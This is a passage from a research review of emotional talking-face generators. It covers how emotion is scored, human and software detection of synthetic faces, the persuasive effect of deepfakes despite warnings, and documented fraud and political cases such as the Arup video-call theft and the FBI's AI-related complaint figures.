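A generator can also score well by learning the same errors as the classifier. Gan and colleagues trained both EAT and their version of Emotion-FAN on MEAD's training actors. They had also used Emotion-FAN to pick about 8,000 emotional clips from VoxCeleb2 for EAT's training. If Emotion-FAN mistook another expression for contempt, EAT could learn to generate that expression and score well for it. EDTalk's training used a different emotion network from the one that scored it, which reduces this risk,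 but the two networks may share some errors.

The best answer to this objection is that people, who never trained on MEAD, also recognise these emotions. In a viewer test by Gan and colleagues, which used portraits from other datasets, 14 people recognised 13% of the emotions in Wav2Lip's videos, 35% in EAMM's, 50% in EAT's and 66% in real video. The classifier gave the same ranking, but EAT's result here is far below its score on MEAD. Some of that drop must come from harder material, since the score for real video also fell.

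### What a face can reveal

All these tests assume that an emotion has a recognisable facial expression. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, and Paul Ekman developed its modern form. As *From seeing to showing* recounts, Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the expressions of six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. MEAD's categories are these six plus contempt and neutral.

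In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenged the assumption that a facial expression reliably shows what someone feels. They accepted that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but argued that a scowl is weak evidence of anger because people also express anger in many other ways and can scowl in other states. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori add in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (2023) that genuine expressions are nuanced, involve the whole body and depend on context.

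Viewers' answers depend partly on whether they choose an emotion from a list or name it themselves. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies of indigenous populations in which people named expressions in their own words. Across cultures, people agreed on valence and arousal but not on the emotion. When viewers have a list, valence and arousal are often enough to find the "correct" label. A viewer who can tell only that a face is unpleasant and agitated can rule out happy, neutral and sad. If that leaves anger, fear and disgust, a guess is right a third of the time, compared with one in eight for a random guess from a list of eight emotions. Emotion-FAN has the same advantage as a viewer with such a list.

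Some large studies support a link between face and feeling. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment that recorded reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. It identified at least 21 kinds of emotional experience, and people's facial movements predicted the average experience of each video very well. Those movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, although many Japanese expressions were subtler. However, the predictions were this good only for averages over many people, and individuals varied a great deal. Barrett's objection is mainly about individuals, so it is compatible with these results.

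Other researchers reject part of the original theory but still hold that faces express emotion. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes an evolutionary view in which some emotions have a facial expression, while others, such as envy and regret, appear to have no distinctive one. On this view, a face classifier could never confirm that a generated speaker looks envious. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out appraisal theory, in which parts of an expression arise as a person evaluates what is happening, and observers infer those evaluations first and then the emotion. If that is right, the order of the facial movements matters, but Emotion-FAN does not take it into account.

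The dispute over felt emotion doesn't directly undermine emotion accuracy, because a generated person feels nothing. A high score shows that a classifier, or a viewer given the same list of labels, can match the face to the intended label. That is useful to an animator who needs an audience to recognise anger. A high score doesn't show that the expression is natural, because an exaggerated scowl can score better than a believable one. It also doesn't show that the anger fits the words, because Emotion-FAN analyses only the face. A generated woman could say "The meeting has moved to Thursday" with the same glare on every syllable and still be counted as a success.

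### Language models as judges

A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures and sometimes sound as well as text, could in principle answer these wider questions. An evaluator could ask it to describe the expression without choosing from a list, or to explain whether the face suits the sentence. *EvalTalker* (2025), which trains an evaluator for videos with several speakers, cites an earlier quality score for talking faces that already uses such a model.

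*Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) suggests how a judge for emotion might work. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of written descriptions of people's emotions, on 10,000 samples in English and Chinese. The judge received eight frames of each video, both descriptions and a detailed scoring guide, and rated each description from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including facial detail. The researchers randomised the order of the descriptions because a judge may favour one position.

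That procedure scores text and would need changes to score generated faces. Eight frames from a five-second clip are more than half a second apart, so a brief angry expression could fall between them. The judge also received no sound, so it couldn't have told whether a face suited the voice.

Researchers are also testing the models used to judge emotion. *MME-Emotion* (2025) benchmarks emotional intelligence in multimodal models, and *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) tests how they reason about emotion from sound and picture together. *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) uses generated video and varies the emotional cues and their intensity in a controlled way. Talking-face papers have been slower to change how they measure emotion. GemTalk, presented in November 2026, still relies on Emotion-FAN, and AUHead uses the classifier from the EAT paper.

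An evaluator could test a new judge before relying on it by swapping the soundtracks of real MEAD clips, so that a happy face speaks in an angry voice. If the judge rates the mismatched clips as highly as the originals, it isn't using the sound. Shuffling the frames would similarly test whether it uses the way an expression develops.

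## Can people recognise a synthetic talking face, and are they swayed by it?

A viewer can see that a generated face is angry and notice just as quickly that it isn't a real person. Emotion scores measure only whether the emotion is recognisable. Many experiments have tested whether people can tell that a face is synthetic, but most used face swaps or still pictures, and those results don't carry over to talking faces.

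Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), put human accuracy near chance across deepfakes of all kinds. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an accuracy of 56.1%, a little better than guessing. Results for video vary more. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier video studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%, and one in which people caught 71% of the easy fakes but only 25% of the very difficult ones. The material in these studies differs so much that an average reveals little about any one kind of fake.

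### Which fakes people catch

Shykula and colleagues report results for each generator separately, which makes their experiment the most useful one for talking faces. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and labelled each one real or fake. They weren't told that half the clips were fake. The table shows selected results.

| Source of the clip | Kind of fake | Answers | Called fake |
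|---|---|---|---|
| EDTalk | talking face | 68 | 89.7% |
| FLOAT | talking face | 75 | 88.0% |
| SadTalker | talking face | 61 | 80.3% |
| EchoMimic | talking face | 69 | 78.3% |
| MEMO | talking face | 207 | 70.5% |
| LatentSync | new lips in real footage | 223 | 45.3% |
| InSwapper | face swap | 46 | 43.5% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | whole scene | 132 | 76.5% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | whole scene | 107 | 25.2% |
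| Real video | none | 3,453 | 25.2% |

Few viewers mistook EDTalk's faces for real ones. With only 68 answers, the true detection rate could be from about 80% to 95%, but even 80% is high. The clips had no sound, so viewers couldn't have noticed an artificial voice or lips that lagged behind the speech. They must have recognised the faces as synthetic by how they looked and moved, and EDTalk's low resolution may have helped.

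LatentSync changes only the mouth in genuine footage, which leaves viewers less to notice. However, viewers spotted 82.6% of the clips from Diff2Lip, which also redraws the lips.

Whole-scene models generate the speaker, clothes and background together from a written description or a first frame. Viewers called clips from one such model, LTX, fake no more often than real clips, so they apparently couldn't tell them apart. OmniAvatar and similar systems build on general video models like these, so the EDTalk result probably understates how convincing the newest talking faces can be.

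*Avatar V* (2026), which introduces a newer system, showed raters a generated clip beside the matching real recording and asked which was real. The raters chose correctly 77.8% of the time. At least one of three raters chose wrongly in 61.1% of cases, but the two figures together imply that a majority did so in at most 6%. Both percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 18 pairs. The task was also easier than judging a video online, because the raters knew that exactly one clip was fake.

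Live conversation seems to make a synthetic speaker easier to recognise. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked with commercial avatars from HeyGen and Tavus. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI agent, and 1% said they never had. Poor mouth synchronisation ranked fifth among the cues they described, just behind an appearance of perfection. Some people also mentioned slow replies, so the 80.5% doesn't measure recognition of the face alone. The question also implied that they had been talking to an AI agent.

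### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The hit rate $H$ is the share of fake clips that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of real clips they call fake. If half the clips are fake, accuracy is $(H + 1 - F)/2$.

Suppose two people each watch 50 fake and 50 real clips. The first catches 35 fakes and wrongly rejects 15 real clips. The second catches only 22 fakes but rejects just 2 real clips. Both are right 70 times out of 100. Signal detection theory separates their ability from their bias:

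$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination, and a positive $c$ means a bias towards answering "real". The first viewer has $d' = 1.05$ and $c = 0$, while the second has $d' = 1.60$ and $c = 0.95$. The second viewer is better at telling real from fake, yet misses more than half the fakes.

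The same distinction changes how to interpret the main result of the DF26 experiment. Viewers identified 52.6% of all whole-scene fakes as fake, a hit rate that Shykula and colleagues describe as barely above chance. But viewers who can't tell fakes from real clips would call both fake equally often, whatever that rate is, and these viewers called only 24.0% of the matching real clips fake. Their accuracy was therefore 64.3%, which is modest but better than guessing. For the LTX clips, accuracy was about chance, at 50.6%.

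Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, found that a crowd was strongly biased towards judging videos real. They asked 271 people to rate silent five-second clips on a scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera", then averaged the ratings for each clip. One group of fakes came from VASA-1 and three other advanced talking-face systems. By these averages, the crowd identified 47.5% of that group as fake and mistook no real videos for fakes. The AUC, the chance that a random fake was rated more suspicious than a random real video, was 91.4%. The crowd therefore ranked the clips well but was too reluctant to call one fake. Each average combines about 17 people's ratings, so a single viewer would probably do worse.

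### Confidence, training and warnings

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a viewer is right. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 780 judgements of video, half of them about deepfakes. Viewers caught 282 of the 390 fakes (72%) and wrongly rejected 82 of the 390 real videos (21%). They were right less often about the fakes, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 3.56 for fakes and 3.57 for real videos. For still faces, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which the people who made the most errors were also the most confident.

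Training may help somewhat. Stockner and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.2% in the still-face experiments designed to improve detection, about six points above the overall average, but this compares different experiments and doesn't directly measure improvement. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of deepfakes in general and found that efforts to improve detection had mixed results. Hasan and colleagues report that people who had used generative AI made fewer errors than people who had never heard of it. But only about nine participants had never heard of it, and experience with AI tools isn't the same as training.

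Warnings do little to help people recognise deepfakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes an experiment in which some people saw a high-quality deepfake among ordinary videos, with no warning. Of these, 32.9% noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only authentic videos. Even after a warning, only 21.6% could pick the fake out of five videos (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*), close to the 20% expected from guessing. There is little evidence on whether rewarding correct answers would help people spot synthetic talking faces.

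### Does a fake still persuade people who know it is fake?

Recognising a fake doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing a viewer. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this using an AI system trained on a three-minute video of an actor. The system generated a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers believed she had eaten meat and gave the video as a reason, compared with 83.3% for a real video of the actor reading the same script.

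When a warning identified the generated video as a deepfake, the share fell to 56.0%, or 28 of 50 people. Some didn't believe the warning, but half of the 30 who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she was guilty.

Two earlier experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky showed viewers a face-swap video of a local official admitting to taking a bribe. After a specific warning, 53% of viewers in one experiment and 47% in the other judged him guilty because of the video. Among people who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out, 12% and 10% did. The influencer experiment had no such control group.

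Another possible explanation for these results is that some participants judged the official and the influencer, who were both fictional, as they would characters in a film. A viewer can call a film character guilty without mistaking the film for evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. They used the commercial tool Synthesia to generate a witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, some viewers were warned and also told that the witness had fraud convictions. The video's effect on them was still half its effect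 on an unwarned group who were told she was a respected doctor.

Participants also believed the witness more, and suspected a deepfake less, when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar.

These experiments don't show that video is especially persuasive, because the people who saw no video never heard the accusation in any form. The available comparisons suggest that fake video doesn't deceive more people than fake text or audio. Podslice's *The Psychology of People*, a secondary account, describes a study in the *Journal of Politics* in which 42% of people believed a fake video, 44% the audio alone and 42% the text. The study is apparently *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025).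 In Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Gillian Murphy, who led a study of false memories, sees no "uniquely powerful threat" in deepfakes compared with older forms of misinformation.

A fake can also damage a reputation even if people don't believe it. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to think that fake videos of politicians were real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

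### What an emotional expression adds

There is little direct evidence on how emotional expression affects people's ability to recognise a synthetic talking face. A good test would show people the same face with an expression that fits the speech, a flat expression and one that contradicts the speech, and ask each time whether the video was real. None of the experiments above did this.

*Speech Driven Talking Face Generation from a Single Image* (2020) comes closest to testing whether emotion control makes a synthetic face look more real. Sixty people rated the realism of clips from 1 to 5. Real video averaged 3.94, a system with emotion control 3.81, and an older system that inferred emotion from the voice 3.71. The difference between the two systems was barely statistically significant. The systems also differed in picture size and design, so the higher rating may have had nothing to do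 with emotion. In the DF26 experiment, viewers recognised clips from EDTalk, which controls emotion, as fake at least as often as clips from SadTalker, which doesn't.

In a second test from the 2020 study, viewers watched clips that combined a voice expressing one emotion with a face expressing another. They relied more on the face, naming its emotion as the main one in 31.4% of their answers and the voice's in 19.6%, where guessing would give about 17%. They had been told that every clip was AI-generated, so the test can't show whether a mismatch exposes a fake.

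A mismatch between the emotions in a speaker's face and voice is weak evidence that a video is fake. *Emotions Don't Lie* (2020) reports that software assigned different emotions to the face and voice in 73% of 15,438 fake videos, but also in 26% of 3,180 real ones. Some of the mismatches in real videos were presumably software errors, and others may have been people smiling while talking about bad news.

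Strong expressions may still reveal flaws in how a face moves. Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, tested software on face swaps and real videos. It classified 72.4% of emotional clips correctly and 55.6% of the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Human judgements agreed with the software's on the emotional clips but not on the rest. Face swaps can also preserve emotion fairly well. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites a study in which people found disgust harder to recognise in swapped faces, but perceived happiness, fear, sadness and anger much as they did in the originals. Neither result necessarily applies to talking faces, because a swap starts from a real performance, while a talking-face system has to generate the expression.

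*Deepfake smiles matter less* reports that people responded less to a smile when they thought the face was AI-generated, while an angry expression kept its full effect. The study used pictures of faces, without speech. If the same holds for talking faces, a warning label would weaken a friendly appeal more than a threat.

### Doubting real video

The opposite error, rejecting real videos, matters more outside the laboratory, where fakes are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and a viewer has the error rates from *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. The viewer catches 72 fakes but also rejects about 2,080 real videos, so only about 3% of the videos they call fake are fake. People who aren't looking for fakes would probably reject fewer real videos, but they would also miss more fakes.

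This suspicion extends beyond faces. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged whether clips of several kinds were real or AI-generated, and were right 60% of the time overall. They often mistook real nature footage for AI.

Warnings about deepfakes can make real videos less convincing. In the second experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, some people read a general reminder that deepfakes exist before they watched a real video of the official's confession. They rated his guilt at 1.49 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.18 among people who had no reminder. Yet they were no more likely to think that the video was a deepfake.

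Warnings that wrongly identified the real confession as a deepfake had a larger effect, reducing the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of it from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the real video of the influencer, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the change in guilt ratings wasn't statistically significant. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason. They also point out that people can exploit the doubt to dismiss an inconvenient but genuine video as a deepfake.

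## What harm has been done with synthetic faces?

Criminals have used synthetic faces to steal money, and the best-documented theft cost one company about US$25 million. A political campaign has used one to make an opponent appear to say things they never said. The methods used to make these faces are much less clear. Most reports use only the word "deepfake", which can mean a talking face generated from a recording, a face swap, or real footage with redrawn lips. None of the public statements about the cases below establishes that software generated a whole face from audio.

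| Case | Reported loss or effect | How the face was made |
|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) | recorded in advance using public footage; exact method unclear |
| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | nearly HK$4 million (US$0.5 million) | altered public footage, played during the call |
| US indictment, November 2026 | about US$129 million, alleged | unknown; the callers copied a face only some of the time |
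| Online loan applications, Hong Kong, 2022–2023 | HK$200,000 (US$26,000) | face swap; unclear whether live |
| Investment videos with Hong Kong officials | no direct losses reported to police by May 2024 | unknown |
| Talarico advertisement, Texas, 2026 | effect on votes unknown | unknown |
| University of Hong Kong, 2025 | alleged sexual images of about 20 to 30 women | AI-made pictures, not talking faces |

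### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, proposing a confidential transaction and a video meeting. China Daily (2024), which named the company in August, reports that the employee's doubts faded when he saw someone resembling the officer and several "colleagues" on the call. He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HK’s first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

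Soon afterwards, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the police said that the scammers had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated, then used deepfake technology to copy their voices. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) also quotes Chan as saying that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, and that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the same account and adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

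These statements rule out a live face swap in the group meeting, but they don't establish how the scammers made the recording. China Daily (2024) reported in March that AI had superimposed real people's faces onto fraudulent footage, which describes a face swap. The same article reported that the scammers had synchronised online footage of the executives with pre-recorded voices, which sounds more like redrawing the lips in genuine video, as Wav2Lip does. The South China Morning Post's early account, *Everyone looked real*, fits either method because it says only that the scammers turned public footage into convincing versions of the participants.

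The fake chief financial officer seems most likely to have been real footage with new lip movements, because the police mention both downloaded video and a copied voice. Colleagues who only had to sit and listen may not have needed new lip movements. A system such as EDTalk could have animated a still picture instead, but nothing in the police statements suggests this. The Standard also mentions "one-to-one" video conferences with staff, which the police description of a recording may not cover.

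The method used to make the faces affects how surprising the deception is. Viewers in the DF26 experiment, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught LatentSync's redrawn lips much less often than EDTalk's faces. The Arup employee was trying to follow a superior's instructions in front of people who seemed to accept them.

In May 2024 fraudsters used a similar call to deceive an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong. The employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and was told to transfer nearly HK$4 million. According to the police, the suspect had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

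Neither account describes the expression on the false officer's face. In the Arup case, the pressure came from the request for secrecy, the stream of instructions and the officer's hurried exit. Emotional control could add a tense or impatient look to suit such a script, but this is an inference. A calm face may be just as persuasive when the supposed speaker is the head of finance.

### The $129 million indictment

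The largest alleged loss involves many companies. On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police in Spain and the UK had arrested them between June and September, and extradition requests were pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the department's term here for what other accounts of the case call artificial intelligence.)

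The indictment alleges that the three targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An accounting department would receive an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, followed by a phone or video call. On these calls, the defendants allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice "and sometimes the image", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). They then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. Prosecutors say Soall usually played the lawyer, using a handwritten script.

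The $129 million can't all be attributed to synthetic faces, because some victims apparently heard only a voice, and much of the persuasion came from emails and ordinary acting. The reports don't explain how the group produced the faces it did use, or whether those faces could respond during a call. The charges are still allegations.

### Investment videos with borrowed faces

Other fraudsters put a well-known person's face in an online video and wait for viewers to respond. A faked television interview showed Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, describing a rare investment opportunity. The government warned the public and police opened an investigation, according to Jiang's *Deepfake video of Hong Kong finance chief Paul Chan*. Later the same month, a second video showed the city's chief executive urging residents to join a high-return scheme. The South China Morning Post's *Hong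 Kong’s John Lee appears in deepfake video endorsing bogus investment scheme* quotes a government spokesman who called the remarks "fictitious". Neither report identifies the technique used to make the video.

Hong Kong police recorded 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, and platforms removed all of them at the police's request. The police received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result, which is some evidence that quick removal limited the damage. But the reports may miss some losses, because a victim who sees a video and then spends weeks talking to a fake adviser may not mention the video when reporting the loss.

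Neither case shows that the makers used emotional control, though it would be an obvious way to add warmth and enthusiasm to these videos. The makers may not have needed it, because real interview footage of a politician already contains suitable expressions.

### What the FBI's $893 million covers

The broadest official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report counts 22,364 "AI Related" complaints in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported). The FBI had not published such figures before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so they can't show a trend.

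A complaint is "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. The label covers chatbot messages, false profiles, cloned voices and forged documents as well as video, and there is no separate total for faces.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million |
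| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $28 million |

Business email compromise includes the kind of impersonation used against Arup, whether by email, by phone or in a virtual meeting. These rows are selected from the FBI's full breakdown by crime, which covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the losses. Even the type of crime is therefore missing for about 40% of the complaints.

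The total could overstate crime committed with AI. Under the FBI's definition, someone who lost $50,000 to a bogus fund that promised "AI trading" could count, even if the criminals used no AI. A complainant may also wrongly guess that a caller's voice was synthetic. And the figure includes the whole loss, even if AI contributed only a few opening messages.

The figure could also be too low, since many people never report fraud and others don't realise that AI was involved. To support the point about unrecognised AI, the FBI compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. This is weak evidence, because the remaining losses could equally have come from scams that used no AI.

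The New York indictment is better evidence of an undercount. The alleged losses of $129 million are more than four times the FBI's AI-related total for business email compromise in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the victims were outside the US and some of the losses may fall in other years. Still, a gap that large suggests companies often don't report such losses to the centre, or don't mention AI when they do.

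People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported $352 million in losses, 39% of the total. Their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint.

Estimates from companies that sell identity checks or deepfake detectors deserve much less weight. These companies benefit from alarming numbers, and an attempt flagged by their software is not a confirmed fraud. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator cited a study, without naming its publisher, that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter. But the Hong Kong police had received three deepfake fraud cases since they began to keep separate statistics in 2023. A later government reply gives three cases for January to November 2024. Police figures miss unreported cases, but they refer to identifiable events.

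### Romance and distress

There is little public evidence about generated faces in romance scams, where one might expect emotional talking faces to do the most damage. The FBI says AI is used in these scams for false profiles, chat scripts and cloned voices, but doesn't mention generated faces. The $19 million in the table therefore can't be attributed to video, and the technique behind any faces the victims saw is unknown.

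The same category includes "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025, and the FBI again describes voice cloning. The FBI also lists a December 2025 public warning about criminals who used altered "proof-of-life" media in false kidnappings. KTVU's summary of the report adds a mention of fake videos of loved ones but gives no case or loss figure.

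Emotional control could plausibly matter more in romance and distress scams than in a payment call. A romance scam depends on affection that lasts for weeks, and a distress scam on a few minutes of fear. A face that smiled at the right moments, or looked frightened while a cloned voice asked for money, might make either scam more convincing. No case described here shows this happening. People quickly recognised the commercial avatars in the DeepSpeak-Agentic experiment, which is a reason to doubt that live talking faces were already good enough for a long courtship. Short recorded messages would be easier to make convincing.

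### Identity checks and job interviews

Some deceptions target a company's checks rather than a person's feelings. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a group in Hong Kong allegedly used stolen identities and an AI face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The applications involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people, including the suspected leader, in August 2023. The police called it the first detected case involving AI face-swapping. Their account is clearer about the technique than those of the other fraud cases here, but they didn't say whether the program worked live or altered recordings.

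The sum is much smaller than the Arup loss. Fraudsters can take millions by deceiving an employee with authority over a company's accounts, but they may get only one modest loan each time they get past an identity check.

Remote job interviews raise a related problem. The FBI reports nearly $13 million in AI-related employment losses. That figure would not include stolen passwords or documents, although the FBI says the usual aim appears to be access to a company's computer network.

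The FBI says that in these interviews the applicant's lips don't fully match the sound, and that a visible cough or sneeze may not match it either. The report attributes the mismatch to altered voices, and a synthetic voice over a real, live face would produce the same mismatch, so it is unknown whether the faces were synthetic.

Emotion probably does little to help a synthetic face pass an identity check, which mainly compares the face with a document. It may matter more in an interview, where a blank expression could put the interviewer off. The FBI's account does not show that applicants controlled the emotion of their synthetic faces for this purpose.

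### Sexual images and extortion

Financial losses are a particularly poor measure of harm from sexual imagery, because a person can suffer lasting humiliation without paying anyone, and many victims are too ashamed to report it. In 2025, the FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints involving crimes against children, with combined losses of only $9,866.

In a case reported in 2025, a law student at the University of Hong Kong was accused of making pornographic images of about 20 to 30 women, including classmates and teachers, without their consent. According to *Hong Kong exploring legislation against AI ‘deepfake’ porn, security minister says* (2025), he allegedly used free online AI tools. The case involved images rather than talking faces.

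An extortion attempt in Macau in 2024 also used pictures, in this case altered nudes, to target members of the Legislative Assembly. Macau Daily Times' *Authorities deny deepfake fraud or extortion cases* (2025) reports that the scheme caused no financial loss. The headline's denial seems at odds with the reported attempt, which suggests that people differ on whether such an attempt counts as a case.

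Official statistics often don't separate AI from older methods. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion (threatening to publish sexual pictures) in 2025, and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to a national child-protection centre. But sextortion often begins when a criminal tricks someone into sending real pictures. Hong Kong police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases of all kinds from January 2025 to May 2026. *LCQ11*, a Hong Kong government reply from July 2026, explains that the police don't count cases involving AI separately because they treat AI as a tool and not a category of crime.

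A talking face could add speech to such material, and emotional control could make the person appear willing or ashamed, which would humiliate them further. Neither of the cases above involved a talking face, and a still picture was enough to cause the harm in both.

### The 2026 midterm elections

By early September 2026, during the US midterm campaign, Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, had released an AI-generated advertisement showing his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue he never gave. According to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), the advertisement turned Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality into "a fictional sermon". Reports describe the video as a deepfake or as AI-generated, but the technique used to make it is unknown.

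Talarico had already been the target of such attacks. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several AI-generated advertisements that a conservative nonprofit had released by June, and concludes that they skewed his words and positions. Texas Standard's *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* reports that candidates increasingly use AI to depict their opponents.

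An invented speech built on a real position is awkward to correct. Talarico's campaign can deny that he gave the sermon, but it also has to explain which of its views he holds. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that a warning label may not undo the impression either. None of this shows that the advertisement changed votes.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted $137 million spent on 220 AI-generated advertisements up to 11 October, according to *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), an article from Raw Story, a partisan outlet. Uses ranged from replacing stock footage to creating deepfakes, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026), so the total covers much more than false speech.

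Emotion could matter a lot in political fakes, because voters judge a candidate's manner as well as the words. The same invented sentence might seem thoughtful if the speaker's face is calm and fanatical if it is angry. The description of the Talarico video as a sermon suggests that delivery was part of its effect, though this is an inference, since the reports don't explain how its makers controlled his expression.

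### When a politician calls real footage fake

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried during the midterm campaign that voters would doubt genuine recordings as well as believe false ones. The best-known documented American case involves a photograph. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a picture of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although journalists and others there had recorded the same crowd.

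That claim was easy to check because many cameras were present. A single recording of a private conversation would be much harder to defend as genuine. False denials are also hard to count, because they require no software and leave no altered file to examine. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that such denials sometimes work. Better control over the emotion in generated faces could make the excuse more plausible for a politician filmed in a rage, because viewers would know that software can generate the anger too. No case here shows anyone using that defence.

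## How well does software detect generated talking faces?

Detection software can be almost perfect at recognising talking faces from generators it was trained on. It does worse with generators or languages that its training didn't include, and in one large test it did no better than guessing when the real and fake videos showed the same people. Most impersonation involves this situation, because the victim usually appears in real footage too.

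### What detectors look for

Most detectors are neural networks that take a video and output a score, with higher scores for more suspicious videos. Developers train them on labelled real and fake examples. The network learns its own cues from those examples, but its design makes some cues easier to learn than others.

Many early detectors looked for the edges where a face swap blends the new face into existing footage, which can show as a mismatch in lighting or skin texture. *TalkingHeadBench* explains that talking-face systems mostly avoid these edges because they generate the whole moving face from a portrait. Systems that redraw only the mouth, such as Wav2Lip, can still leave a seam.

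Detectors can also use texture. A generator builds a large picture from a small grid of numbers, which can leave faint, regular patterns that a camera wouldn't produce. Some detectors look for these patterns directly in the pixels. Others first split the picture into coarse and fine detail, known as low and high frequencies, which may make the patterns easier to find.

Detectors that use movement compare frames, because a single frame may look flawless even when the teeth change shape or the skin slides over the jaw between frames. One detector, TALL, arranges several frames as thumbnails in a single picture so that an ordinary image network can compare them.

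LipForensics uses a network trained to read lips to detect unnatural mouth movements. LipFD compares the timing of the lips with the sound. But a detector that relies on timing errors may detect few in videos from EDTalk and other systems whose SyncNet scores are better than those of real footage.

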